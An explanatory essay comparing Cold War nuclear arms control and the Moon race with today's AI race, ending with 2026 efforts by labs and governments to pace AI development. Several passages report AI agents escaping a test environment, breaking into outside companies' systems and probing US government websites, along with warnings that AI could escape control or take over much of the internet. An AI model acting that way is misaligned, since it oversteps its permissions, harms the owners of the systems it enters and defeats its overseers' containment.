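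American analysts could monitor nearly every test of the missile, so they knew a lot about its design and performance but very little about how many the Soviets were building. According to the CIA's history, they would have preferred not to estimate how many there were, but military planners needed a figure. The analysts found no firm evidence of missile bases and reasoned that the bases might be somewhere they could not look. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model.

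Politicians made the error worse by comparing what the Soviets could build with what the Americans planned to build. The Defense Department did not begin to estimate what the Soviets probably would build until January 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the confusion by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

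The US armed services also had a stake in the answer. The Air Force, which stood to get most of the new missiles and bombers, often argued that the estimates were too low, while the Army, which competed with it for money, often argued that they were too high. The two services were also developing rival medium-range missiles that did much the same job, the Air Force's Thor, built by Douglas, and the Army's Jupiter, built by Chrysler. After Sputnik, the government ordered both into production. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, count about a dozen strategic weapons programs that the government started or sped up at the same time.

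In the Arms Control Association's article, Greg Thielmann points out that governments often seek expert advice on a threat from companies that could win contracts to counter it. Opposition politicians gained too. John F. Kennedy used the Air Force's higher numbers in his 1960 presidential campaign.

The Americans seem to have made this mistake because they assumed that the Soviets would build as many missiles as they could. The services and politicians who benefited from the high estimates had little reason to question that assumption. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the CIA had no missile program to promote and its estimates were also far too high. Nor does a lack of evidence, since British analysts came closer with much the same intelligence.

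Spy satellites eventually showed that the Soviet Union did not have the missile lead Americans had feared. The first successful mission flew in August 1960, but Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only in late 1961. By then the American build-up had its own momentum, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviets tried to make up for their weakness by placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962. American fear of a Soviet lead had helped to provoke the build-up that put the Soviets ahead in ICBMs around 1970.

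### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its government proposed putting them under international control. An early version, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, called for an international authority to take over dangerous nuclear work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators.

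The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should go first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States proposed to reduce its arsenal in stages, taking each step only after the matching controls were in place. The Soviets wanted to ban the bomb before discussing controls. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that a UN commission adopted the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet participation.

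Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, and the Americans would still have known how to build more after giving those up. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. For a similar reason, Chinese commentators object to Amodei's proposal to slow down while keeping an American lead.

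A fairer plan might also have failed. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its first one in 1949. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviets. He later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood President Truman would not give up his either. If so, both leaders preferred having the bomb to joint restraint, and no amount of inspection would have changed that.

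### How rivals reached agreements without trust

Later agreements succeeded partly because they required less. The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in 1962. The next year, they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and each government could detect such tests without entering the others' territory. The three governments could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left these tests out of the ban and continued them.

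The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty suited both superpowers because neither wanted more countries to get the bomb. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith about their own arsenals.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their arsenals in 1972. By then each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so falling slightly behind was no longer so frightening. Each could also count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. One agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Another restricted each side's missile defenses, which would have given the other side a reason to build more missiles to get through them.

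Neither government had to trust the other, because each could expect to notice serious cheating in time to respond. Each could also accept the balance that the agreements preserved. These conditions had not existed in 1946.

But the agreements restricted only what they named. The 1972 freeze covered launchers, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. The world's total kept rising to a peak of about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of the reduction since then took place in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the total was about 12,187 by January 2026, 83 percent below the peak. It is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for military use rose by about 130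 in a year, to 9,745.

### The end of the last limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, according to Good Authority. It expired on February 5, 2026. Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump called this a "good idea," but his government never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister then said his country would respect the limits only as long as the United States did.

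Such a promise makes sense in an assurance game, but it depends on each side knowing what forces the other has. The treaty required the two governments to share this data, but they stopped in 2023.

Eighty years after the Baruch Plan, the countries with the most nuclear weapons and those with fewer still disagree about who should move first. The Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China, which has about 620 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China has long insisted that they make cuts first. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning, Trump said he had asked the Chinese to stop building weapons and they had asked in return whether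 he would give up 2,000 of his, which he would find hard to do.

### What carries over to AI

The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in January 2025. Sputnik was a real achievement, but Americans took it as a sign of a missile force that did not exist. R1 was likewise evidence of a Chinese company's abilities, but not of the Chinese government's intentions. Anyone can test a public model, so analysts are unlikely to misjudge one as badly as they misjudged Soviet missile numbers. They could still be very wrong about unreleased models or a rival's goals. Governments also get much of their expertise on AI from companies that benefit from alarm about China, as the Air Force and its contractors benefited from alarm about the Soviets.

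The Manhattan Project also casts doubt on the idea that American labs would slow down if they learned that China was not racing to AGI. The labs would still be competing with one another, their researchers would still be curious, and, unlike the Manhattan Project, the labs would still have customers.

The agreements of 1963 and 1972 are the best evidence that hostile governments can restrain themselves without trusting each other. They worked where each side could see what the other was doing, which is much harder with AI. Rivals might start by limiting whatever is easiest to observe, though the rise in warheads after 1972 is a warning that competition can shift to whatever an agreement leaves out. The United States and China have not yet done even that much. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports only that Trump said he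 and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good.

### What does not carry over

Nuclear arms treaties limited weapons that governments owned, but companies own the most capable AI, so an AI treaty would have to bind companies as well as governments. A lab would also lose sales by giving up a model, whereas a government saves money by giving up warheads.

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and which inspectors can track. Anyone who obtains an AI model's weights can easily copy them. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to bomb material because training a frontier model requires large numbers of them, but the chips also have many harmless uses.

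A country has enough nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack. Extra warheads then add little to its safety, and for decades China kept far fewer than the superpowers. Nobody has identified a level of AI at which a country could safely stop. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. States have no experience of making such threats work, and sabotage is harder to trace than a missile attack.

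Unlike a warhead, AI could also act on its own and escape its makers' control. Before the first nuclear test, Los Alamos physicists calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. AI researchers have no comparable way to rule out a catastrophe. The danger of losing control gives rivals a selfish reason for restraint that the nuclear powers lacked, if their leaders believe the danger is real.

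### How people in the AI race use the comparison

American officials tend to invoke the Manhattan Project as a reason to hurry. In November 2025, Trump said the Genesis Mission, a government program to speed up science with AI, was comparable to it in urgency and ambition. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, and during that time it did not stop the Soviet program or make Stalin accept the Baruch Plan. This history does not support what the comparison suggests, that one country can win such a race for good.

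At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a different nuclear comparison, likening selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But chips are not weapons, and most buyers want them for ordinary business. Uranium enrichment equipment would be a closer match, since it can produce both fuel for power stations and material for bombs, and governments restrict its sale for that reason.

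Others use the nuclear precedent to argue for control. In 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. But those inspectors mainly monitor countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect those leading in AI. It would also have less time to win their consent. The first limits on the superpowers' arsenals came 27 years after Hiroshima, while AI models now become much more capable within months.

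## What the space race shows

The United States and the Soviet Union also raced to the Moon, and that race ended. It grew out of the Soviet launch of Sputnik on October 4, 1957. The satellite was an 84-kilogram metal ball that did little except send radio beeps. The rocket that carried it added to American fears of a missile gap, but the contest in space was mostly about prestige. Each government wanted to show the world that its political system produced better science and engineering.

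### From Sputnik to a fixed goal

President Dwight Eisenhower said the satellite itself did not worry him, but it alarmed Congress and much of the public. Within a year the United States had created two agencies and passed an education law. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the Defense Department set up in February 1958, later paid for much of the early research on AI. Seibert (2025) describes NASA, the civilian space agency founded that year, as a direct result of Sputnik. The National Defense Education Act put about $1 billion into student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Sputnik helped supporters of federal aid to education get such a law after years of trying.

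The United States made the Moon its goal only after another Soviet success. On April 12, 1961, Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, which NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* says greatly embarrassed the United States. Eight days later, President Kennedy asked his vice president to find a dramatic space project in which the country could win. The Soviets were ahead because they had more powerful rockets, but neither country had one that could land people on the Moon, so choosing that goal removed much of the Soviet lead. On May 25, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing before the end of the decade.

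In a recorded meeting the next year, Kennedy told James Webb, the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space." He was willing to spend so much only because of the Soviets. The table shows NASA's share of federal spending. The figures come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, except the one for 2025, which comes from The Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration.

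| Year | NASA's share of federal spending |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.2% |
| 1964 | 3.5% |
| 1966 | 4.4% |
| 1968 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 2.3% |
| 1975 | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 0.35% |

For the first three years, the United States had no opponent in the race to land on the Moon. Soviet leaders doubted that the Americans were serious, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, and approved their own landing program only in August 1964. The American program had helped to create its own competitor. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* says that a NASA test that May, which put a dummy Apollo spacecraft into orbit, alarmed Soviet managers most.

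By 1963, many Western politicians and journalists had concluded that the Moon race was a fraud, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race*. The Soviets were indeed not yet trying to land anyone on the Moon, but within a year they were. Evidence that the Chinese government is not racing to AGI could go out of date just as quickly.

### Rivals inside the Soviet program

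The Soviet space program was less centralized than NASA. Its spacecraft and rockets came from design bureaus, state organizations that worked much like aerospace companies and competed for government contracts. Sergei Korolev's bureau had launched Sputnik and Gagarin, Valentin Glushko's built the best rocket engines, and Vladimir Chelomei's built missiles and wanted a larger role in space exploration. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) shows how their rivalry damaged the N-1, the rocket meant to take a cosmonaut to the Moon.

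Korolev and Glushko quarreled over what the N-1 should burn. Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen, which could lift more, but the oxygen had to stay extremely cold. Glushko wanted toxic propellants that could sit in a rocket for long periods. The armed forces preferred these because their missiles had to be ready to fire at any moment, so engines that burned them would also bring Glushko military contracts. In July 1962 a government commission unanimously chose Korolev's option. Glushko refused to build the engines, even after Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house to make peace. The job went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer whose bureau had never flown a rocket engine.

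Both men cited the United States to support their case. Glushko said it was moving to the propellants he favored, while Korolev said 95 percent of American work on rocket engines used liquid oxygen. Soviet officials often couldn't tell real American projects from journalists' speculation, so a designer could nearly always find an American example that suited him. Anthropic and Nvidia now cite China in much the same way to support opposite policies on chip exports.

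A well-connected Soviet designer could still win support for a rival project after losing a decision. Glushko joined Chelomei in proposing another Moon rocket, the UR-700, and the government paid them to work on it while more than 500 organizations were already building the N-1. It canceled the UR-700 in 1968. The Soviets ran a separate program to fly two cosmonauts around the Moon without landing, using another rocket designed by Chelomei's bureau.

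The Soviet armed forces controlled much of the money and thought Moon flights were a waste of it. According to Siddiqi, Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky said in 1965 that the country could not afford them. The Soviet effort to land a cosmonaut on the Moon cost about 4.5 billion rubles. At the official exchange rate, which is a poor guide to what rubles could buy, that was about $5 billion, roughly a fifth of what NASA expected to spend on Apollo.

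To save time and money, the program's managers decided not to build a stand for testing the N-1's entire 30-engine first stage before it flew. One of Korolev's deputies resigned over the decision. All four N-1s that flew between 1969 and 1972 failed before the first stage had finished firing.

Competition between companies can speed up a country's progress, but the Soviet designers' rivalry divided a budget that was already too small. American AI labs also duplicate one another's work, but they can better afford to because they have far more money and don't all depend on the same ministry for it.

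### Offers to cooperate

On September 20, 1963, Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. The two countries had come close to nuclear war less than a year earlier and had just agreed to ban most nuclear tests. Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that the Soviet delegates seemed delighted. Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for the Soviets over the Baruch Plan and was now foreign minister, called the speech "very good."

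The reaction in Washington was worse. Aviation Week's report from that month, reprinted in *From The Archives*, said most observers thought the United States either could not meet its deadline for a landing or no longer wanted to pay for one. Congressman Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, told his staff he would as soon cooperate with a rattlesnake. Another House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested to $4.2 billion. Congress then barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

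Kennedy had justified Apollo as a way to beat the Soviets, so the program became harder to defend once he proposed making them partners. The White House argued that the American effort allowed him to make the offer "with no suspicion anywhere that we speak from weakness." Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, thought the Soviets were unlikely to use negotiations to delay Apollo while they pressed ahead alone, because he saw no sign of a large Soviet effort to land on the Moon.

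Khrushchev's son later wrote that his father was generally receptive to a joint program, though the Soviet missile forces opposed it. Kennedy's assassination two months after the speech ended any serious Soviet interest and made it politically difficult to cut Apollo, which had become his memorial. Nobody can know whether the two governments would have agreed on a joint program or made it work.

Kennedy's speech also accepted a Soviet proposal to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which had a more lasting result. The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature on January 27, 1967, bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on the Moon and prohibits countries from claiming the Moon as territory. Neither government had to give up anything it already had. The treaty also reduced the disadvantage of coming second, since whoever landed first could not keep the other out. In Gan's model of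 AI labs, a smaller prize makes competitors slow down. But the main prize in the Moon race was prestige, which the treaty did not affect, and neither country slowed its lunar program because of the treaty.

The treaty had gaps. The Soviets tested a weapon that would enter orbit but come down before circling the Earth once, and the US government decided these tests did not break the treaty.

### Two fatal accidents

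On the evening of the day the treaty opened for signature, a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, during a rehearsal on its launchpad in Florida. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, and many materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inward, the rising pressure held it shut.

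The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and found that the organizations responsible had not recognized this. It also found signs of hurry. North American Aviation, the contractor, had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and 209 pages of revised test procedures came out the evening before the test. The board concluded that the late revisions did not contribute to the fire and made no finding about schedule pressure.

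*Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' report on the fire, blamed complacency. NASA had used pure oxygen safely for years, so its staff stopped seeing it as dangerous. But a footnote quotes testimony from Webb that suggests the schedule also contributed. He said the redesigned spacecraft included some improvements that NASA had known about before the fire but could not have made "without major change in the whole schedule."

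Soon after the fire, flight director Gene Kranz told his team that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule." He repeated the speech to the Senate half a century later, in *NASA Exploration Plans* (Kranz, 2019). *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history from Apollo Explorer, argues that the schedule was only part of the cause, because nobody had understood how dangerous the cabin was. Both explanations are probably partly right. A slower schedule would have let engineers fix the problems they knew about, but it would have helped with a danger they had overlooked only if someone had used the time to look for it.

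In March 1967 Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that American haste had caused the deaths of the Apollo 1 astronauts and that the Soviets were in no such hurry. By then their new Soyuz spacecraft had failed all three of its uncrewed tests, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*. The first broke down on its return and had to be destroyed, the second attempt ended in an explosion that wrecked the launchpad, and the third sank in a lake with a hole in its heat shield. Most of the designers still recommended putting a cosmonaut on the next one. No Soviet crew had flown for two years, while NASA had flown ten missions in its Gemini program, and Soviet leaders wanted a success around the May Day holiday.

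Soyuz 1 took off on April 23 with Vladimir Komarov aboard. He died the next day when his main parachute jammed in its container and the backup tangled with a smaller parachute. The official inquiry blamed a design flaw in the container. It was unlikely to blame political pressure, because Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party official in charge of it, had pushed for the launch himself. The Space Review blames that pressure, along with a system in which majority votes overruled at least three objectors. Vasily Mishin, who had led the design bureau since Korolev's death in 1966, denied in 1990 that deadlines had led his deputies to make mistakes.

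None of the objectors had foreseen the parachute problem, but a second Soyuz, due to launch the next day, had the same flaw. One more uncrewed flight would therefore probably have exposed it without killing anyone, so the case against haste is stronger for Soyuz 1 than for Apollo 1.

### What the delays cost

NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968, about 20 months after the planned date of the first Apollo mission. It used the time to redesign the cabin, fit a quick-opening hatch and set up a safety office independent of the flight program. Uncrewed tests continued, and parts of Apollo that were behind schedule, such as the lunar lander, had time to catch up. By May 1967 NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost had risen by about 2 percent. Two senators, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, argued that NASA should be willing to miss the 1969 deadline for the sake of safety, and wrote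 that the goal was "more incentive than directive." NASA still met the deadline.

The United States lost little from the long delay, partly because other parts of the program weren't ready and partly because the Soviets also flew no crews for 18 months after Komarov's death. An AI lab that paused while its rivals kept working could lose much more.

The Soviets also became more careful. In late 1968 they had a chance to send two cosmonauts around the Moon before the Americans. Two uncrewed spacecraft made the trip that autumn, but both had serious problems on the way back, so the Soviets canceled the crewed flight they had proposed for early December, even though they knew the Americans were about to make the trip. Later that month, NASA's Apollo 8 carried three astronauts around the Moon on a rocket that had never flown with a crew.

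### How the race ended

On July 3, 1969, a Soviet N-1 Moon rocket fell back onto its launchpad and exploded. Seventeen days later, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon. NASA landed five more crews by December 1972 and canceled three other planned landings. The Soviets turned to space stations, suspended the N-1 in 1974 and claimed that they had never been racing to land anyone on the Moon. Many people believed them until 1989, when the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* described the secret program. By denying that it had raced, the Soviet government could drop out without admitting defeat.

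In July 1975, an American Apollo spacecraft docked in orbit with a Soviet Soyuz commanded by Alexei Leonov, who had been the favorite to become the first cosmonaut on the Moon. Engineers from the two countries had to develop a docking system together and share details of their spacecraft, which would have been far harder while each country was trying to land first. Because the joint flight took place six years after the Moon landing, it is good evidence that rivals can cooperate once a race is over, but weaker evidence that cooperation can end a race.

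### Why AI may be harder to stop

The Moon race had a finish line that everyone could recognize. After Armstrong walked on the Moon, the Soviet Union could no longer put the first person there, however much it spent. Landings also earned almost no money, so once the United States had won the prestige, neither government had much reason to keep paying for more.

The AI race has no agreed finish line. When OpenAI's leaders began talking about the arrival of AGI, nobody declared the race over. Each improved model also brings in money, regardless of who releases it first.

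American spending began to fall before the Moon landing, although this contrast suggests that the race stopped because someone won it. Funding peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, according to The Planetary Society's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise and Fall) of Planetary Exploration Funding*. NASA's share of federal spending had dropped from 4.4 to 2.3 percent by the end of the 1969 budget year on June 30, three weeks before Armstrong's first step. That was about three-fifths of the whole fall between 1966 and 1975.

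Part of the early decline in spending probably happened because NASA had a fixed goal. It knew what a Moon landing required, and once it had built the launch sites and developed the rockets, it could spend less. An AI lab has no similar point at which it has enough chips.

But NASA was also losing out to other uses of public money. Between 1966 and 1968, as the Vietnam War grew, the military's share of federal spending rose from 42.1 to 45.1 percent. The share for health and human services rose from 4.2 to 7.3 percent, after the government began paying for older Americans' medical care. The United States was already cutting back while the Soviets could still have beaten it around the Moon, and Congress gave NASA $511 million less than the agency requested for 1968.

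A race can slow down before anyone wins if the people paying for it come to prefer something else. Congress could slow Apollo by passing a smaller budget. It could do the same to a government AI program, but the frontier labs get most of their money from investors and customers, who would have to lose interest separately.

The Soviet Union could also accept losing the race to the Moon. Its military had always cared more about missiles, so the country lost prestige but remained just as able to defend itself. A government that fears defeat in AI as much as Bessent does will find it much harder to accept second place.

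## The attempts of 2026 to slow development

Nobody controls the AI race the way Congress controlled Apollo's budget, so people who wanted to slow it in 2026 had to persuade the companies and governments competing in it. If competition sets the pace, labs would be willing to slow down together but reluctant to do so alone. In practice, they mostly talked about slowing down together, and each pause that did happen was by a single company acting alone.

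### From a promise to an option

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind. In June, it called instead for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development together. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic argued Claude was already writing most of the company's code and nobody had the tools to deliberately slow this process if it kept compounding. The call did not commit Anthropic to anything until those tools existed.

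The next month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies' systems. It shut down the unreleased research model involved and paused part of its training.

On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need "the option to buy time." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

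By the next day, 1,224 people had signed. Mowshowitz quotes a slightly earlier count by company, which uses LinkedIn for the number of employees, so the percentages are rough:

| Company | Signers | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Senior people signed at a higher rate, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, though OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future." Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard is sometimes the one that refuses to pause, and xAI fits that pattern. But Meta was also behind, and a substantial number of its employees signed.

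The request was narrow enough that people could support it whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the signers had conceded too much to win such broad support. He called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but objected that it recommended "security measures" and "oversight" without addressing whether either could restrain an AI that was improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement understated the danger, but thought fewer people would have signed it if the wording had been stronger.

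Some signers pointed to practical obstacles. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law, which can treat an agreement between competitors to delay their products as an illegal restriction of competition. His colleague Dean Ball wrote that a slowdown could begin with just the United States and China rather than a worldwide system.

### How the government delayed three models

The US government had already shown in June that it could hold models back when it wanted to. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation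 and Security* (2026), the White House promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation."

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models became available again on July 1, according to Lawfare. Nolan reports that officials then decided OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and divide it into restricted tiers.

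In June, export controls that the US government had built up to slow China kept an American lab's best products off the market for 19 days. No company's voluntary promise had delayed a release as much that year. But the government was deciding who could use finished models, not how fast anyone could build the next ones.

Critics objected to the government's methods. On September 9, advocacy groups asked Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish the framework officials use to review models. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details. LawAI, a legal research group, argued against the government using powers designed for other purposes on frontier AI, with no due process for the company affected. It said Congress should fix this with legislation as soon as possible. As of December 4,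 none of the three main frontier AI bills had become law, according to Transformer.

Secrecy matters for pacing because a lab that doesn't know the rule can't tell whether its rivals face the same one. If it suspects that they don't, it will see a delay as a penalty for being unlucky or out of favor.

### Three steps and the replies

According to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), Bloomberg reported on September 11 that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. Amodei published his plan the next day in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

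Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was OpenAI's breach, which he thought every lab should treat as if it had happened to them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

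1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress." Amodei said that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
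3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Amodei also answered the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He agreed that this was true in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. Models were then so weak, he wrote, that studying them for signs of dangerous behavior was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

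Altman publicly supported pacing on September 14. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that it would have a downside but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Altman also warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands. His support for standards that bind everyone, like Hassabis's answer at Davos, is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

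Musk's record is harder to interpret. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded xAI the same year. xAI did not join the July statement but did join the September White House agreement, which put no limit on the speed of development.

Two weeks after Altman had spoken only of slowing down alongside others, OpenAI stopped training again without waiting for anyone else. On September 25, it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer, and within hours it said it had paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

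### Trump's answer

That same week, Trump hosted Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House. The two agreed to share information about AI dangers, and the visit also produced the hotline for reporting serious incidents. Trump then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes." According to Condon, he said, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot."

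The two leaders had agreed on a measure that did not weaken either country's position in the race, and Trump ruled out measures that would set a country back.

On September 29, Trump brought the heads of the main AI companies to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's new name for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Basu describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but no court will enforce it.

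The accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI or what they may build. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start." David Sacks, who now advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Two months later, on December 3, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to their first deadlines. They are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors will therefore start work a month before the deadline for the standards they will use to judge the companies. Still, if governments or companies ever agreed on a speed limit, evaluators who know a lab from the inside could check whether it was complying.

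### What Anthropic offered in November

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei still thought that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposed that Congress pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to stop models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

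The speed limit, the newest of these ideas, would be a waiting period during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposed length as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially," which an expert agency could extend substantially. The developer could still sell the model or use it for safety research, and its researchers could keep working with the previous model. The wait would slow the feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps to build the next.

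Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. It will apply after the company trains each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to driving toward a cliff in fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers per hour. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the slower speed to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude stand between today's models and a critical level. Six 14-day waits would delay that level by at most 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during them.

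Amodei would have the law impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic will accept alone. The difference gives a rare measure of how competition affects a company's caution. Part of it may come from wariness about an untested idea, but a lab that feared no competitor would have less reason to start with so short a wait.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying the company had decided to require a higher standard of both "than we had at that time." Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the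 decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

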